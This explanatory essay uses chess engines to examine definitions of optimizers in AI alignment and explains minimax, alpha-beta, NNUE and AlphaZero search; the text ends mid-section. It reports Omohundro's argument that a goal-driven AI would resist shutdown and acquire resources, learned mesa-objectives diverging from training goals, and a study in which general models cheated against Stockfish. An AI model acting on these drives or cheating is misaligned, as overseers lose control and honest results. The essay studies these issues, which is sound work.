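# Chess engines as examples of optimizers: explicit search and learned evaluation

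## What counts as an optimizer, and why chess engines became the standard example

A chess engine is a program that takes a chess position and returns a move. The classic design searches through possible continuations, scores the positions at the end of them, and plays the move that leads to the best score. Researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with getting AI systems to do what people intend, worry about *optimizers*, roughly systems that search through possible actions for the one that best serves some objective, because such a system can be very effective at reaching the wrong objective. They often use chess engines as an example because the classic design fits this description and is easy to picture.

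The chess example is older than the field. *Chess and Informatics*, a history of computer chess from the University at Buffalo, begins with papers from the 1950s by Alan Turing, Claude Shannon and others. Programs first beat club players in the 1960s. In 1978, International Master David Levy won a ten-year-old bet by beating the program Chess 4.7 with a score of 4.5 to 1.5. In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov 3.5 to 2.5.

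Chess engines now choose moves in different ways. Some search using rules that people wrote, some search guided by a neural network, and some pick a strong move from a single pass through a network, without any search. Whether all of them are optimizers depends on the definition, and people have used at least two.

### One position and the vocabulary of search

In one example position, White has a king on g1, a rook on d1 and pawns on f2, g2 and h2. Black has a king on g8, a rook on e8, a knight on d5 and pawns on f7, g7 and h7. It is White's turn, and nothing defends the knight.

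White has 17 legal moves. Each leads to a new position with its own legal replies, and the whole branching structure is the *game tree*. A *ply* is one move by one side. If the white rook takes the knight, Black has 20 replies. One of them, rook to e1, is checkmate because White's own pawns block the king's escape and White's rook, now on d5, no longer guards the first rank.

An *evaluation function* is a rule that assigns a position a number, its *value*, which estimates how good the position is for one side. The simplest kind counts material: 9 for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight, and 1 for a pawn. White has 8 points here and Black has 11, so the position is worth −3 to White. Taking the knight brings the count to 0, so a program that uses this function and looks one ply ahead takes the knight and is checkmated on the next move. A program that looks two plies ahead finds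 the checkmate, scores the capture as a lost game, and plays one of the moves that keep the score at −3, such as pawn to h3, which gives the king an escape square.

*Search* means generating possible continuations at run time, scoring them and choosing by the scores. *Minimax* is the rule for carrying scores back up the tree. V(p, d) is the value to White of position p, searched d plies deep. When d is 0, or the game is over, V is the evaluation of p. Otherwise V(p, d) is the largest V(q, d − 1) among the positions q that one move can reach if it is White's turn, and the smallest if it is Black's. The resulting line of best play by both sides is the *principal variation*. With 30 legal moves at every turn, a tree four plies deep ends in 810,000 positions, so practical engines use shortcuts such as alpha-beta search, a form of minimax that skips branches that cannot change the choice.

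A program can also arrive at pawn to h3 by using a *policy*, a rule or network that assigns each legal move a probability. A policy learned from a large collection of games might put most of its probability on h3 simply because strong players tend to make room for the king in similar positions. It need not generate a single continuation to do so. *Look-ahead* falls between a policy and search, and is weaker than search. It means representing future moves and using them to choose the present one, whether or not the program compares alternatives.

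*Elo* ratings measure playing strength, and the difference between two players' ratings predicts their results against each other. A player rated A should score on average 1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400)) points per game against a player rated B, with a draw worth half a point. A lead of 200 points predicts a score of about 0.76, and a lead of 400 about 0.91. Ratings are comparable only within one pool of players, so the same rating on a website where people play and on a list of engines does not mean the same strength.

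### Optimizing, and having been optimized

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer, in the stricter sense, as a system that internally searches a space of possible outputs, plans, policies or similar for elements that score high on an objective function it explicitly represents. The paper names planning algorithms as optimizers, and the two-ply program above fits the definition. It searches the set of two-ply continuations, and its objective is the material count plus a rule about checkmate.

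This definition is *mechanistic*. Whether a system is an optimizer depends on the algorithm it runs, and cannot be settled from its behaviour alone. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a bottle cap, which keeps water in a bottle very reliably but runs no search for ways to do so. Its designer did the searching, so the cap is a product of optimization but not an optimizer. Similarly, training reduces the errors of a neural network that classifies images, but the network itself generally does not search through alternatives.

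Training, though, is itself a search through possible settings of the network's weights, keeping those that do better on the training objective. Hubinger and colleagues call this outer process the *base optimizer*. If it produces a network that also runs a search, that network is a *mesa-optimizer* (from the Greek for "below"), and the objective its search uses is the *mesa-objective*. The mesa-objective is whatever worked during training, not something a person wrote down, and it may later diverge from the training objective. In their toy example, an agent learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. In a maze with blue doors and red objects that aren't doors, it may navigate skilfully to the red objects.

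A hand-written chess engine is thus an optimizer but not a mesa-optimizer, since programmers put the search there on purpose. A network that learned chess is the harder case. It might contain a search or it might contain something more like a very large stock of good habits, and the quality of its moves does not by itself decide between them. (Whether training should be expected to produce searching networks in general is a separate argument, for later.)

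In a footnote, Hubinger and colleagues say that their ultimate concern is optimization towards a coherent but unsafe objective. Their definition assumes that search provides enough structure to expect coherent objectives, though they say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for this. If it is not necessary, a system could be judged harmless under the mechanistic test because it does not search, and still steer the world strongly towards a particular outcome.

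### Definitions that go by behaviour

The chess program entered philosophy as an example of something a person can predict without looking inside. In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) described three ways to predict a chess computer's next move. From the *physical stance*, one traces the electrical states of the hardware, which is possible only in principle. From the *design stance*, one follows the program's instructions and assumes that it works as built. Dennett thought the best programs of the day were already too complex for even their own designers to predict this way. That leaves the *intentional stance*, in which one assumes that the program is well designed, attributes certain information and goals to it, and works out the most rational move given both.

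Dennett calls anything that people can usefully predict in this way an intentional system. He sets aside the question of whether it *really* has beliefs and desires, because the predictions are the same whichever words one uses. The choice of stance depends on a person's purpose. An opponent takes the intentional stance, a programmer redesigning the machine takes the design stance, and someone repairing it takes the physical stance. Because the computer only plays chess, Dennett calls its rationality "pinched and artificial".

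*Belief in Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2008) uses chess to explain what it means to believe that one player is stronger than another. In its example, Kasparov plays a lesser grandmaster, "Mr. G". A weak player asked to predict either one's next move can only guess whatever looks best, and so makes the same guess for both. Believing that Kasparov is stronger means expecting the game to end in one of the positions where he has won, even without being able to predict his moves. Yudkowsky compares this to being driven to the airport through a strange city, where the passenger can't predict any single turn but can be confident of the destination. He calls the general phenomenon an "optimization process".

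*Vingean uncertainty*, a page on the alignment explainer site Arbital, applies the point to a machine. Anyone who could predict each of Deep Blue's moves could play as well as Deep Blue, so its programmers had to give up predicting them, though they still knew how the games were likely to turn out. The page then imagines an opponent called RandomBlue, which picks each move at random using the probabilities you would have given to Deep Blue's options. You would have the same expectations about each player's next move, but different expectations about how the game will end. If Deep Blue makes a move you thought unlikely, you should suspect that the move is stronger than any you had considered and lower your estimate of your own chances, whereas an unlikely move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

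*The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) turns this sort of observation into a definition. An *optimizing system* is a physical system that tends to move from any of a broad set of starting configurations (the *basin of attraction*) into a much smaller set of target configurations, even if disturbed along the way. A ball in a valley is a weak example and a growing tree is a strong one, though neither contains a search. The bottle cap also fails this definition, but for a different reason. Water that starts inside the bottle stays inside, but a molecule placed outside doesn't tend to return, so the target set is no smaller than the basin.

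Flint always considers the whole system together, which for chess means the program, the board and the opponent. The targets are the positions in which the opponent has lost, and the opponent's moves are the disturbances. Optimizing systems also differ in *retargetability*, Flint's term for whether a tiny change can give the system a new target while leaving it just as effective. A robot's goal may be stored in a few memory registers that can be changed, but a ball rolling downhill has nothing comparable to adjust.

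So in the *behavioural* sense, an optimizer is a system that reliably brings about a narrow set of outcomes from many starting points, whatever its mechanism. (Dennett was after belief and desire and was not defining optimizers, but the intentional stance belongs on this side of the line, since it too goes by what a system does.)

### Selection, control, and one program that gets two verdicts

Demski objected almost at once that the mechanistic definition left out too much. *Selection vs Control* (2019) splits optimization into two clusters. A *selection* process can try many candidates, score each, and output only the best; simulated annealing and natural selection are examples. A *control* process gets only one path through the world. A heat-seeking missile cannot fly ten trajectories and keep the best one, and every correction it makes changes which corrections are available next. Hubinger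 and colleagues had defined optimizers as selection processes. Demski objected that, under this definition, a thermostat, a plant or a guided missile is no more an optimizer than a bottle cap, although a missile may carry a model of its target's position and use it to steer.

A chess program is both a controller and a selector. It is a controller in the game, because it cannot take a move back and every move counts. A conventional engine is also a selector, because it examines and scores a great many moves before it plays one. Demski calls this use of selection the best known way to build a powerful controller and says that game-playing AI is "best viewed through both lenses". A controller's success depends on what happens in the real environment, while a selector's depends on how well it picks among options inside its own model. Unlike most problems outside board games, chess has rules that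 give an engine a perfect model of the board, so its mistakes come from its evaluation or limited depth, and hardly ever from a mistaken idea of what a move does.

The disagreement between the definitions is easiest to see with a program that does no selection itself. One example is a program that plays the ending of king and rook against a lone king, which the stronger side can win in at most 16 moves. To build it, someone works backwards from every checkmate, finds the best move for each position with the stronger side to play, and stores these moves in a table. The finished program looks up the position and plays the stored move.

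By the definition of Hubinger and colleagues, an endgame table that lists a move for each position is not an optimizer, because it doesn't search or represent an objective. Like the bottle cap in their paper, it is the product of an optimizer, in this case the procedure that filled it in. By Flint's definition, the table, the board and the defender together are an optimizing system. They reach checkmate from almost any starting position, whatever the defender does, and if somebody moves the defending king to a different square halfway through, the entry for the new position still leads towards mate. The intentional stance also works, since an opponent who has never seen the table can predict its play by asking what the best move is. In Demski's terms, the table is control without selection, or more exactly control that an earlier selection process produced.

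None of these verdicts is mistaken, but they support different inferences. Arguments go wrong when someone shows that a system is an optimizer in the behavioural sense and then draws conclusions that require the mechanistic sense. A neural network that chooses each move in a single pass is an awkward case, similar to the lookup table. It behaves like an optimizer, but nobody can tell just by looking at its weights whether it contains stored answers, a search, or a mixture.

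### The clear case and the counterexample

Alignment writers have used chess programs as an example in two conflicting ways. The earlier use starts with Omohundro (2008), who opens a paper on the drives of AI systems by asking whether a chess-playing robot could cause harm, and answers that it could. In a talk on the same argument, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro defined an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to accomplish some goal, regardless of how it works inside. If such a system is powerful enough to modify itself, it has reason to remove inconsistencies from its preferences, since anyone can exploit an agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis. In the limit, it behaves as if it maximized a utility function, a single scale of how desirable each outcome is. It then has reason to write that function down explicitly and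 protect it from change.

A chess-playing robot that is switched off wins no more games, so its utility function ranks being switched off among the worst outcomes, and preventing it becomes a subgoal. More computing power and energy help with nearly any goal, including chess, so acquiring them becomes another subgoal. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) uses the same example of a robot whose utility function rewards winning as many games as possible against good players. Chess suits the argument because winning games is an innocent goal, so if the robot resists being switched off, the cause cannot be a malicious objective. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares found such arguments intuitively compelling but "primarily philosophical", and set out to give them a mathematical form.

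Real engines do none of this, however strong they get. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* notes that a novice facing the best modern program cannot imagine everything it might do on the board, yet knows that it will not reach out and upset the board. Chess programs have therefore also become a counterexample, since they plan far better than any human but have no goals outside the game. Strictly, they do not refute Omohundro, who was writing about systems that can model themselves and their surroundings. An ordinary engine's game tree has no branch in which someone switches the engine off. But chess programs do show that search plus an explicit objective is not enough to produce the drives. The search also has to cover a model of the world that includes the off switch.

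Whether chess engines have goals is still disputed. *The Problem* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued that superintelligent AI will very likely show goal-oriented behaviour, because such behaviour is "essentially the same thing" as solving problems over a long time horizon. *Chess bots do not have goals*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, uses chess engines as a counterexample. It argues that after training, a chess bot gets no reward for winning, does not react when its opponent makes illegal moves, and does not seek out further games to win. The reply accepts that "trying to win" describes the bot very well as long as only legal moves are considered. But it argues that a great many utility functions fit that description on legal moves, that only a few of them still fit it in the wider world, and that nothing in the training favours those few.

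A MIRI staff member who had worked on *The Problem* answered that chess systems are safe because they are narrow, and not because they lack goals. Their possible outputs are so few that a person could list them all and check that none is dangerous. MIRI had meant chess only as an existence proof, to show that a machine can outdo people at a cognitive task and pursue one end coherently over many turns. The post's author replied that what matters is the narrowness of the training, not the number of outputs, and that a language model trained to play chess well would not pick up a desire to win either. (General models told to win can behave quite unlike engines: Morris (2025), in *Sore loser*, reported on a study in which some of them, set against the engine Stockfish, cheated by using Stockfish itself.)

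Much of this disagreement is about the word "goal". AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* argues that, in general, the kind of goal-directedness favoured by economic pressure or training may not imply a zealous drive to control everything. The two sides agree on most of the facts about chess engines, including that an engine steers very hard towards winning but only chooses among legal moves. They disagree about what to expect when training covers a much wider domain. Chess engines cannot settle that question, but they can help with the more basic one of how strong play and internal search are related.

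### Three questions to ask of a chess program

Since "is it an optimizer?" gets different answers from different definitions, it is more useful to break it up. These three questions apply to any program that plays chess:

1. Does it compare possible futures at run time?
2. Is its objective separate from the rest, so that someone could replace it?
3. Does more run-time computation improve its play?

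Comparison is central to the mechanistic definition because a system that compares possible futures can come up with actions that nothing in its history rewarded. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of humans, who build computers although evolution never selected anyone for doing so. A system that only applies learned habits would more likely just perform worse in unfamiliar situations, which is a different problem from competently pursuing the wrong goal.

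Having an explicit objective affects how easily people can change what a program does. In the two-ply program, the scoring rule is a few lines of code. If someone reverses the sign of every score, the same search works just as skillfully toward getting White checkmated. This is retargetability in Flint's sense. People can inspect and correct an objective that is kept in one place, but that objective can also be wrong while everything around it works well. The rook-ending table has no separate objective, so someone would have to rewrite it entry by entry to make it lose.

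Run-time computation is an appealing criterion because an experimenter can test it from outside, by giving the program more time and watching its rating. A summary of Beren's *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation* separates direct optimization, which works out a good response on the spot, from amortized optimization, which evaluates a fixed function learned earlier, and treats the two as ends of a spectrum. *Amortization* here means doing the heavy computation during training so that a network can approximate its result later with little computation. A direct optimizer can usually use extra time to find better moves, whereas a purely amortized one has already done its optimizing in training. Whether extra computation improves play also matters for Omohundro's argument, because a chess player has a reason to acquire computing power only if it would help the player win.

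The same program can get a yes on some of these questions and a no on others. A deep searcher with a hand-written evaluation gets a yes on all three, and the rook-ending table gets a no on all three. But suppose a program runs a neural network once on each of the 17 positions that White could reach in the example above, and plays the move with the best score. It compares futures, but only one ply ahead. Its objective is hard to separate from everything else encoded in the network's weights. Once it has scored all 17 positions, more computing time doesn't change its move.

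## Deep Blue and Stockfish: search written by hand

People wrote the search in Deep Blue and the open-source engine Stockfish by hand. Both engines have two main parts, one that goes through possible positions and one that scores them. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026) traces this division to a 1952 paper by Turing and notes that in most board games neither part plays well without the other. Handwritten scoring rules are too crude to pick good moves without search, and a search needs a way to score the positions where it stops.

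Deep Blue and Stockfish are the clearest real examples of optimizers in the mechanistic sense. Since 2020, though, Stockfish has used a neural network to score positions, so only its search is still hand-written.

### Minimax and alpha-beta on a small tree

Suppose a program running minimax has three moves, A, B and C, and the opponent has three replies to each. The numbers are evaluations of the resulting positions from the program's side.

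| Move | Value after each reply | Value of the move |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 12, 8 | 3 |
| B | 2, ?, ? | at most 2 |
| C | 14, 5, 2 | 2 |

The opponent will answer A with the reply worth 3 and C with the reply worth 2. B is worth at most 2, because the opponent can choose the reply worth 2. So the program plays A, and the position is worth 3, whatever the values of the replies marked with question marks.

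Alpha-beta search applies this observation by tracking two numbers as it moves through the tree. *Alpha* is the score the program can already guarantee elsewhere in the tree, and *beta* is the score the opponent can already limit it to. Once alpha is at least as large as beta, the remaining moves in that position cannot affect the final choice, so the search skips them.

```
search(position, depth, alpha, beta):
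    if depth = 0 or the game is over:
        return evaluate(position)
    if it is the program's turn:
        best = -infinity
        for each legal move:
            best  = max(best, search(position after move, depth - 1, alpha, beta))
            alpha = max(alpha, best)
            if alpha >= beta: stop looking at moves
    else:
        best = +infinity
        for each legal move:
            best = min(best, search(position after move, depth - 1, alpha, beta))
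            beta = min(beta, best)
            if alpha >= beta: stop looking at moves
    return best
```

On the small tree it runs like this:

1. The search starts with alpha at minus infinity and beta at plus infinity. It looks at all three replies to A and returns the smallest value, 3. Alpha at the top of the tree is now 3.
2. It turns to B, taking alpha = 3 along. The first reply is worth 2, so beta drops to 2. Alpha is now larger than beta, and the search abandons B without looking at the other two replies.
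3. It turns to C, again with alpha = 3. The first reply is worth 14 and the second 5, and neither is low enough to rule C out. The third is worth 2, which does rule it out, but by then there is nothing left to skip.

The program has examined seven of the nine final positions and found the same value as full minimax. Alpha-beta search always returns the same value as minimax searching to the same depth.

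### How much it saves

If every position has b legal moves, a tree d plies deep has b^d final positions. According to Plaat, any method must examine at least b^⌈d/2⌉ + b^⌊d/2⌋ − 1 of them to be certain of the minimax value, where ⌈ ⌉ rounds up and ⌊ ⌋ rounds down. This is roughly b^(d/2), the square root of the number of final positions.

The exponent halves because the tree needed to prove a bound on a position's value branches fully only at every second ply. To show that the position is worth at least 3, the program needs only one good move at each of its own turns, but it has to check every reply. To show that the position is worth at most 3, it has to check all its own moves, but needs only one good reply to each.

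For the tree of 810,000 positions in the earlier example (30 moves per position, four plies deep), the minimum is 1,799. A program that reaches the minimum can search about twice as deep in the same time.

How close alpha-beta gets to the minimum depends on the order in which it tries the moves. In the small tree, the minimum is five positions, but alpha-beta needed seven because the reply that ruled out C came last. If it had tried that reply first, it would have ruled out C after examining one position. In the worst order, alpha-beta saves nothing. Much of chess programming therefore consists of guessing the best move before searching it. According to Plaat, typical strong programs try the best move first at more than 90% of positions.

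Some of the guesses are simple rules of thumb. Many programs try captures first, since material usually dominates the evaluation. They also try *killer moves*, which have just caused a cutoff in a similar position. (Barbara Liskov, who later won a Turing Award for other work, first described these.)

A more general method is *iterative deepening*. The program searches one ply deep, then starts again and searches two plies, then three, until its time runs out. Repeating the shallower searches adds little work. With 30 moves per position, the trees of depth one, two and three have 27,930 final positions between them, against 810,000 at depth four. The program can stop at any time with a usable move, and it can use the results of each search to decide which moves to try first in the next.

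The program keeps those suggestions in a *transposition table*, a large store of positions it has already searched. The table also saves work when different move orders lead to the same position. For example, if White opens by pushing the queen's pawn and the c-pawn, and Black pushes the queen's pawn in between, the position is the same whichever pawn White pushes first.

When moves are well ordered, the first is probably the best, so the program can calculate its exact value and then only check whether each other move is better. This yes-or-no search takes less work than finding a move's exact value, and the program does the full calculation only when the answer is yes. Stockfish uses this method, called principal variation search. In experiments that Plaat cites, these yes-or-no searches changed the number of final positions by around 20% in tournament-quality programs.

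### Where the search stops

A search has to stop at some depth, and it misses anything that happens even one ply later. Chess programmers call this limit the *horizon*. The one-ply program took the knight because the checkmate that followed was beyond its horizon.

The *horizon effect* can be worse than an oversight, because a program may choose moves that push a loss beyond the depth of its search. Suppose a program searches six plies, and the opponent captures its trapped bishop on the sixth, for a score of −3. If the program first advances a pawn to attack the opponent's queen, the opponent spends a move taking the pawn, and the capture of the bishop is delayed to the eighth ply. At the sixth ply the program has then lost only a pawn, for a score of −1, so it gives up the pawn. On its next turn the search again reaches the capture of the bishop, and the program will play another such pawn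 move if one is available. It ends up losing the bishop *and* the pawns, although every decision was correct according to the scores it had.

*Quiescence search* is the standard partial remedy. When the program reaches its depth limit, it checks whether the position is quiet enough for a static score to be reliable. If pieces are still under threat, it keeps searching until the position is quiet. This prevents the crudest mistakes, such as stopping just after a queen has taken a protected pawn and counting the pawn as a gain. But a quiescence search that followed only captures would still miss the checkmate in the knight example, because the mating rook doesn't capture anything.

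Programs therefore also extend the search in particular places, for instance by looking one ply deeper when a king is in check. They can search other moves less, or not at all. Early programs ran on slow computers, so they used fixed rules to discard moves that looked bad. Plaat reports that programs using such rules too easily missed tactics, and that chess and checkers programmers went back to searching every move once they had enough computing power.

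Pruning later returned in subtler forms. In *null-move* pruning, the program tests what would happen if the side to move passed. If the position is so good that even passing would lead to a cutoff, some real move would almost certainly cause one too, so the program skips the full search. This reasoning fails in *zugzwang*, where every legal move makes the player's position worse and passing would be better, but the rules don't allow it.

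Unlike alpha-beta cutoffs, these forms of pruning can change the answer. A modern engine's search therefore relies on many guesses about which lines are worth examining, and no longer reliably computes the minimax value at a given depth.

### Deep Blue

Deep Blue combined this kind of search with a hand-built evaluation function. The team behind its predecessor, Deep Thought, had devised *singular extensions*, which search deeper when one move looks much better than the alternatives. Plaat reports that Deep Blue also had a database of exact results for endgame positions with five pieces and some with six, so it didn't have to estimate those.

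Hand-built evaluations of this period usually have the form

h(s) = c₁f₁(s) + c₂f₂(s) + … + cₙfₙ(s)

where s is the position, each f measures one feature of it and each c is the weight of that feature. In a material count, each feature is White's lead in one type of piece and each weight is that piece's value. A programmer might add a feature for a king that has no escape square, with a small penalty attached. In the example position, the program would then lean towards pawn to h3 even before it had searched far enough to find the checkmate.

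Plaat says that the Deep Blue team spent years refining the features and weights in its evaluation, and that correcting a fault in one type of position may create a weakness in another. The team also made some effort to tune the weights automatically. Others who have done this, using grandmaster games or games the program plays against itself, often report weights that differ considerably from the hand-tuned ones and that "work, but don't make sense". Many chess programmers then compromised between weights that scored well and weights they could understand.

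Deep Blue's search examined far more positions than any human could, but this was useful only because its evaluation, which encoded years of human chess knowledge, could distinguish better positions from worse ones. So people were only partly right when they said that its win over Kasparov was a victory of brute force over human intellect.

### Stockfish and its small network

Stockfish began the same way. Plaat, whose preface dates from April 2020, describes its evaluation as conventional, with features that people designed and weights that they tuned. Stockfish 11 was the last major release of this type. The Stockfish team estimated that, on an ordinary four-core processor, it could play the human world champion on equal terms even if the champion had a thousand times as much thinking time.

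On August 6, 2020, the Stockfish team announced that it had added a second evaluation, an *efficiently updatable neural network* (NNUE). The idea came from programmers of shogi, the Japanese relative of chess. For a while the program contained both evaluations, and either could supply the values for the same alpha-beta search. According to the encyclopedia article *Stockfish (chess)*, Stockfish 12, the first release with the network, reportedly won ten times as many game pairs (two games from the same opening with the sides swapped) against Stockfish 11 as it lost. The developers removed the hand-written evaluation completely in July 2023.

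Like the weighted sum it replaced, the network takes a position and returns one number, an estimate of how good the position is. It doesn't propose moves or look ahead.

Plaat recalls that researchers long considered neural networks too slow and too inaccurate to be useful in games. Speed was the difficulty because an alpha-beta search needs to score a huge number of positions, and a network that took a hundred times as long per position would have to be far better to make up for the lost depth. NNUE gets around this by taking advantage of how little neighbouring positions in a search differ.

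An older technique, the *piece-square table*, stores one value for each type and colour of piece on each square, say 3.2 for a white knight on f3 and 2.8 for one on g1. The evaluation is the sum of these values over all the pieces. When the knight moves from g1 to f3, the program subtracts 2.8 and adds 3.2 instead of adding everything up again.

NNUE does the same with lists of numbers in place of single values. Its input is a long series of yes-or-no features, such as "there is a white knight on f3", and only a small fraction of them are true in any one position. Each feature has its own list of weights, w. The first layer adds up the lists of all the true features to get a running total, the *accumulator*:

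a = b + Σ w(feature), over the features that are true

where b is a constant list. After the knight's move, the new accumulator is

a′ = a − w(knight on g1) + w(knight on f3)

With 32 pieces on the board and one feature per piece, calculating the sum from scratch means adding 32 lists, while updating it after a move means subtracting one list and adding another. A capture requires subtracting a third list, for the captured piece. In some versions, the features also record the king's position, so a king move changes many of them and the program has to rebuild at least part of the sum.

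A few layers then turn the accumulator into a single score. The program has to calculate these layers in full every time, but they are tiny. Because they are non-linear, the network can value a combination of features differently from the sum of its parts, which a piece-square table cannot do. For example, a knight on f3 can be worth more when certain other pieces are around it.

The design has changed repeatedly. According to a release note in the forum thread *New engine releases & news H1 2026* (2026), the engine PlentyChess introduced inputs that describe threats between pieces, and Stockfish, Reckless and other engines have since adopted them. In February 2026, Stockfish's developers doubled the size of one of its small layers from 16 to 32, which a smaller accumulator had made practical.

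The current release, Stockfish 19, adds inputs for pairs of pawns. The Stockfish team measured a gain of up to 44 Elo over Stockfish 18, which had gained up to 46 over Stockfish 17.

The training data has also grown, from millions of positions for the first networks to hundreds of billions now. The team has rescored all of them with a strong network from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that has a much larger network and uses Monte Carlo tree search instead of alpha-beta. This is a fairly pure form of amortization. The large network is too slow to run at every position of an alpha-beta search, so the developers run it in advance and train the small one to approximate its evaluations.

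### How Stockfish compares with Leela

The Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC) ends each season with a 100-game match called the superfinal. Leela won Season 15 in 2019, but Stockfish has won every season since Season 18. The two met in each superfinal from Season 23 to Season 28, and Leela scored between 41.5 and 48 points out of 100, according to Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*. Stockfish won the latest of these matches, in 2025, by 57.5 to 42.5.

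Leela missed the final of Season 29, which ran from January to April 2026. Stockfish finished the preceding league with 35 points, Reckless with 34 and Leela with 31, according to Chessdom's *Reckless breaks a duopoly in a historic computer chess shake-up*. Stockfish then beat Reckless 59 to 41 in the final. A poster in the forum thread *TCEC S29 Superfinal* (2026) noted that Leela had finished level with Stockfish in their league games against each other, but another poster dismissed the result because there were so few games.

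The margins depend on how the organizers set up the games. Because top engines are now so hard to beat, the superfinal uses openings that heavily favour one side, and each engine plays the favoured side in turn, as the African Chess Confederation explained in its report on Season 23. The hardware also differs. One poster in the thread *LC0 at position 10-11 in current TCEC and CCC tournaments* complained that Leela needed eight graphics cards, costing about €20,000, to match Stockfish on a €500 processor. The matches therefore compare whole systems and are weak evidence about which kind of search is better.

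Stockfish isn't first on every rating list. In September 2026, CCRL (2026), a group that rates engines by playing them against each other, had Reckless at 4101 and Stockfish 18 at 4093 in Fischer random chess, where the pieces start in shuffled positions. The two were effectively tied, since the error margins were 8 or 9 points. The list did not yet include Stockfish 19.

### What the engine is maximizing

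It is natural to say that a chess engine's objective is to win. In the code, that is only partly true.

With perfect play by both sides, every chess position is a win, a draw or a loss, and an engine that could search to the end of the game would need no other values. When a search reaches checkmate, the result is exact because the rules define it. Endgame databases also give exact results. Stockfish 16 began to display a forced win from a database as 200 minus the number of plies needed to reach it, so that a quicker win shows a higher number. Everywhere else, the engine can't search to the end, so it maximizes an estimate, the evaluation, in place of the remaining search.

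Chess engines traditionally report scores in *centipawns*, or hundredths of a pawn. Since Stockfish 15.1, a score of 100 centipawns in Stockfish has instead meant a 50% chance of winning against an equal opponent. This is closer to the goal of winning than a count of material, but it is still a prediction about games between fallible players.

The ending of king and rook against king is a simple case that shows how far the estimate can stray from the goal. Suppose the two-ply program from the earlier example, with its material count, plays the stronger side. Every position in which the rook is safe scores +5, so unless checkmate is within two plies, the program has no basis for choosing between safe moves. It will probably move its pieces aimlessly until the game is drawn under the fifty-move rule. The win can take 31 plies, and the material count doesn't measure progress towards it.

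A programmer would fix this by adding a bonus for driving the defending king to the edge of the board. The program would then win by pursuing a goal that the rules of chess don't reward, and that helps only because kings on the edge are easier to mate.

An engine's evaluation can be described either as its objective or as its estimate of how well it is doing at the real objective, checkmate. The first description fits the definition of Hubinger and colleagues more literally, since the evaluation is what the search compares. The second better explains why engines have evaluations at all and why checkmate overrides every estimate. The choice makes no difference to predicting the engine's moves, but it does affect what counts as a mistake. If a program gives up pawns to delay the loss of a bishop beyond its search depth, then under the first description it pursues a slightly wrong goal well,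 and under the second it has the right goal but misjudges the position.

Plaat points out that search also tends to amplify errors in the estimate, because minimax repeatedly takes the maximum of unreliable values and does nothing to smooth them out. Suppose a position has 30 equally good moves, and the evaluation of each is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of half a pawn. The program picks the move with the highest score, and that score will on average be about a pawn too high. In theory this can make deeper search give *worse* results, an effect called search pathology. Plaat says this rarely occurs in practice, and in chess, at least, searching deeper corrects more errors than it amplifies.

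Winning also matters outside the engine, because Stockfish's developers accept or reject changes by having versions play each other on a shared testing system, which can use tens of thousands of processor cores. According to the release notes from Stockfish (2026), the larger layer mentioned above failed its test at a short time limit, with 49,649 wins and 49,635 losses in 189,184 games. At a longer limit it passed after 37,902 games, with 9,833 wins and 9,509 losses, a score of about 50.4%. The developers use these tests to select for wins, but the resulting program maximizes a number that has tended to go with winning.

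This resembles the gap between a training objective and a mesa-objective, but Stockfish is not a mesa-optimizer, because people wrote its search. Since 2020, Stockfish has been an optimizer with a hand-written search and a mostly learned objective, a combination that the usual description of chess engines omits.

### The three questions

The engine clearly compares enormous numbers of possible futures at run time, though pruning means that it examines some of them only briefly.

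Stockfish also plays better with more run-time computation, because iterative deepening uses any extra time to search deeper. Stockfish 11's thousandfold time handicap against the human champion shows how much thinking time it can give up. Software improvements also save time. The Stockfish team said that someone upgrading from version 14 to version 17 could analyse games at least six times as fast at roughly the same quality.

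Stockfish's developers showed, in one sense, that the objective is separate and replaceable. For almost three years the engine contained two evaluations that could feed the same search, and then they deleted one. Replacing an evaluation with its negative is a harsher test than replacing it with a better one.

Suppose someone puts a minus sign in front of the network's output and changes nothing else. The engine now chooses moves that lead to the positions it used to rate as worst for itself, so it gives away its queen and leaves its other pieces where the opponent can take them. But the score for checkmate is set in a different part of the code and keeps its old sign, so the engine still tries to avoid being mated when its search finds the threat, and still plays a forced mate if it happens to find one.

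To make the engine play to lose, one would have to reverse the scores for checkmate and the endgame databases as well as the evaluation. The same search would then probably be less efficient, because it contains some knowledge of the original goal that reversing the scores doesn't change. Trying captures first is a poor guess for a player who wants to lose material, so alpha-beta would find fewer cutoffs and reach less depth. The developers also kept their pruning rules because those rules helped to win games, and nobody has tuned them for losing.

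Small changes to the objective have become harder since Stockfish switched to a neural network. In a hand-written evaluation, a programmer could make the engine value its knights more highly by raising one weight. The network has no single number for the worth of a knight, so the programmer would have to train a new network or add a separate term outside it.

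## AlphaZero: search guided by a learned network

Stockfish's network scores positions, but hand-written code decides which positions to examine. AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, learned to do both. Silver, Hubert and colleagues first described it in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) and published a fuller account in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (2018). AlphaZero was given only the rules, began with random play, and learned by playing against itself. Leela Chess Zero follows the same design.

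AlphaZero's network takes a position and returns a policy and a value. The policy gives each legal move a probability, P. The value, v, estimates the result of the game for the side to move, from −1 for a loss through 0 for a draw to +1 for a win. The search uses the policy to select moves to examine and the value to evaluate the resulting positions.

### One simulation

The search is a form of Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which grows a tree of positions unevenly by visiting promising moves more often. Plaat dates the method to 2006 and recalls how strange it seemed to researchers used to minimax, because it deliberately skips some moves.

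The tree grows by one *simulation* at a time. For every move in the tree, the program stores the policy's probability P, the number of visits so far, n, and Q, the average value of the positions those visits reached. A simulation has four stages:

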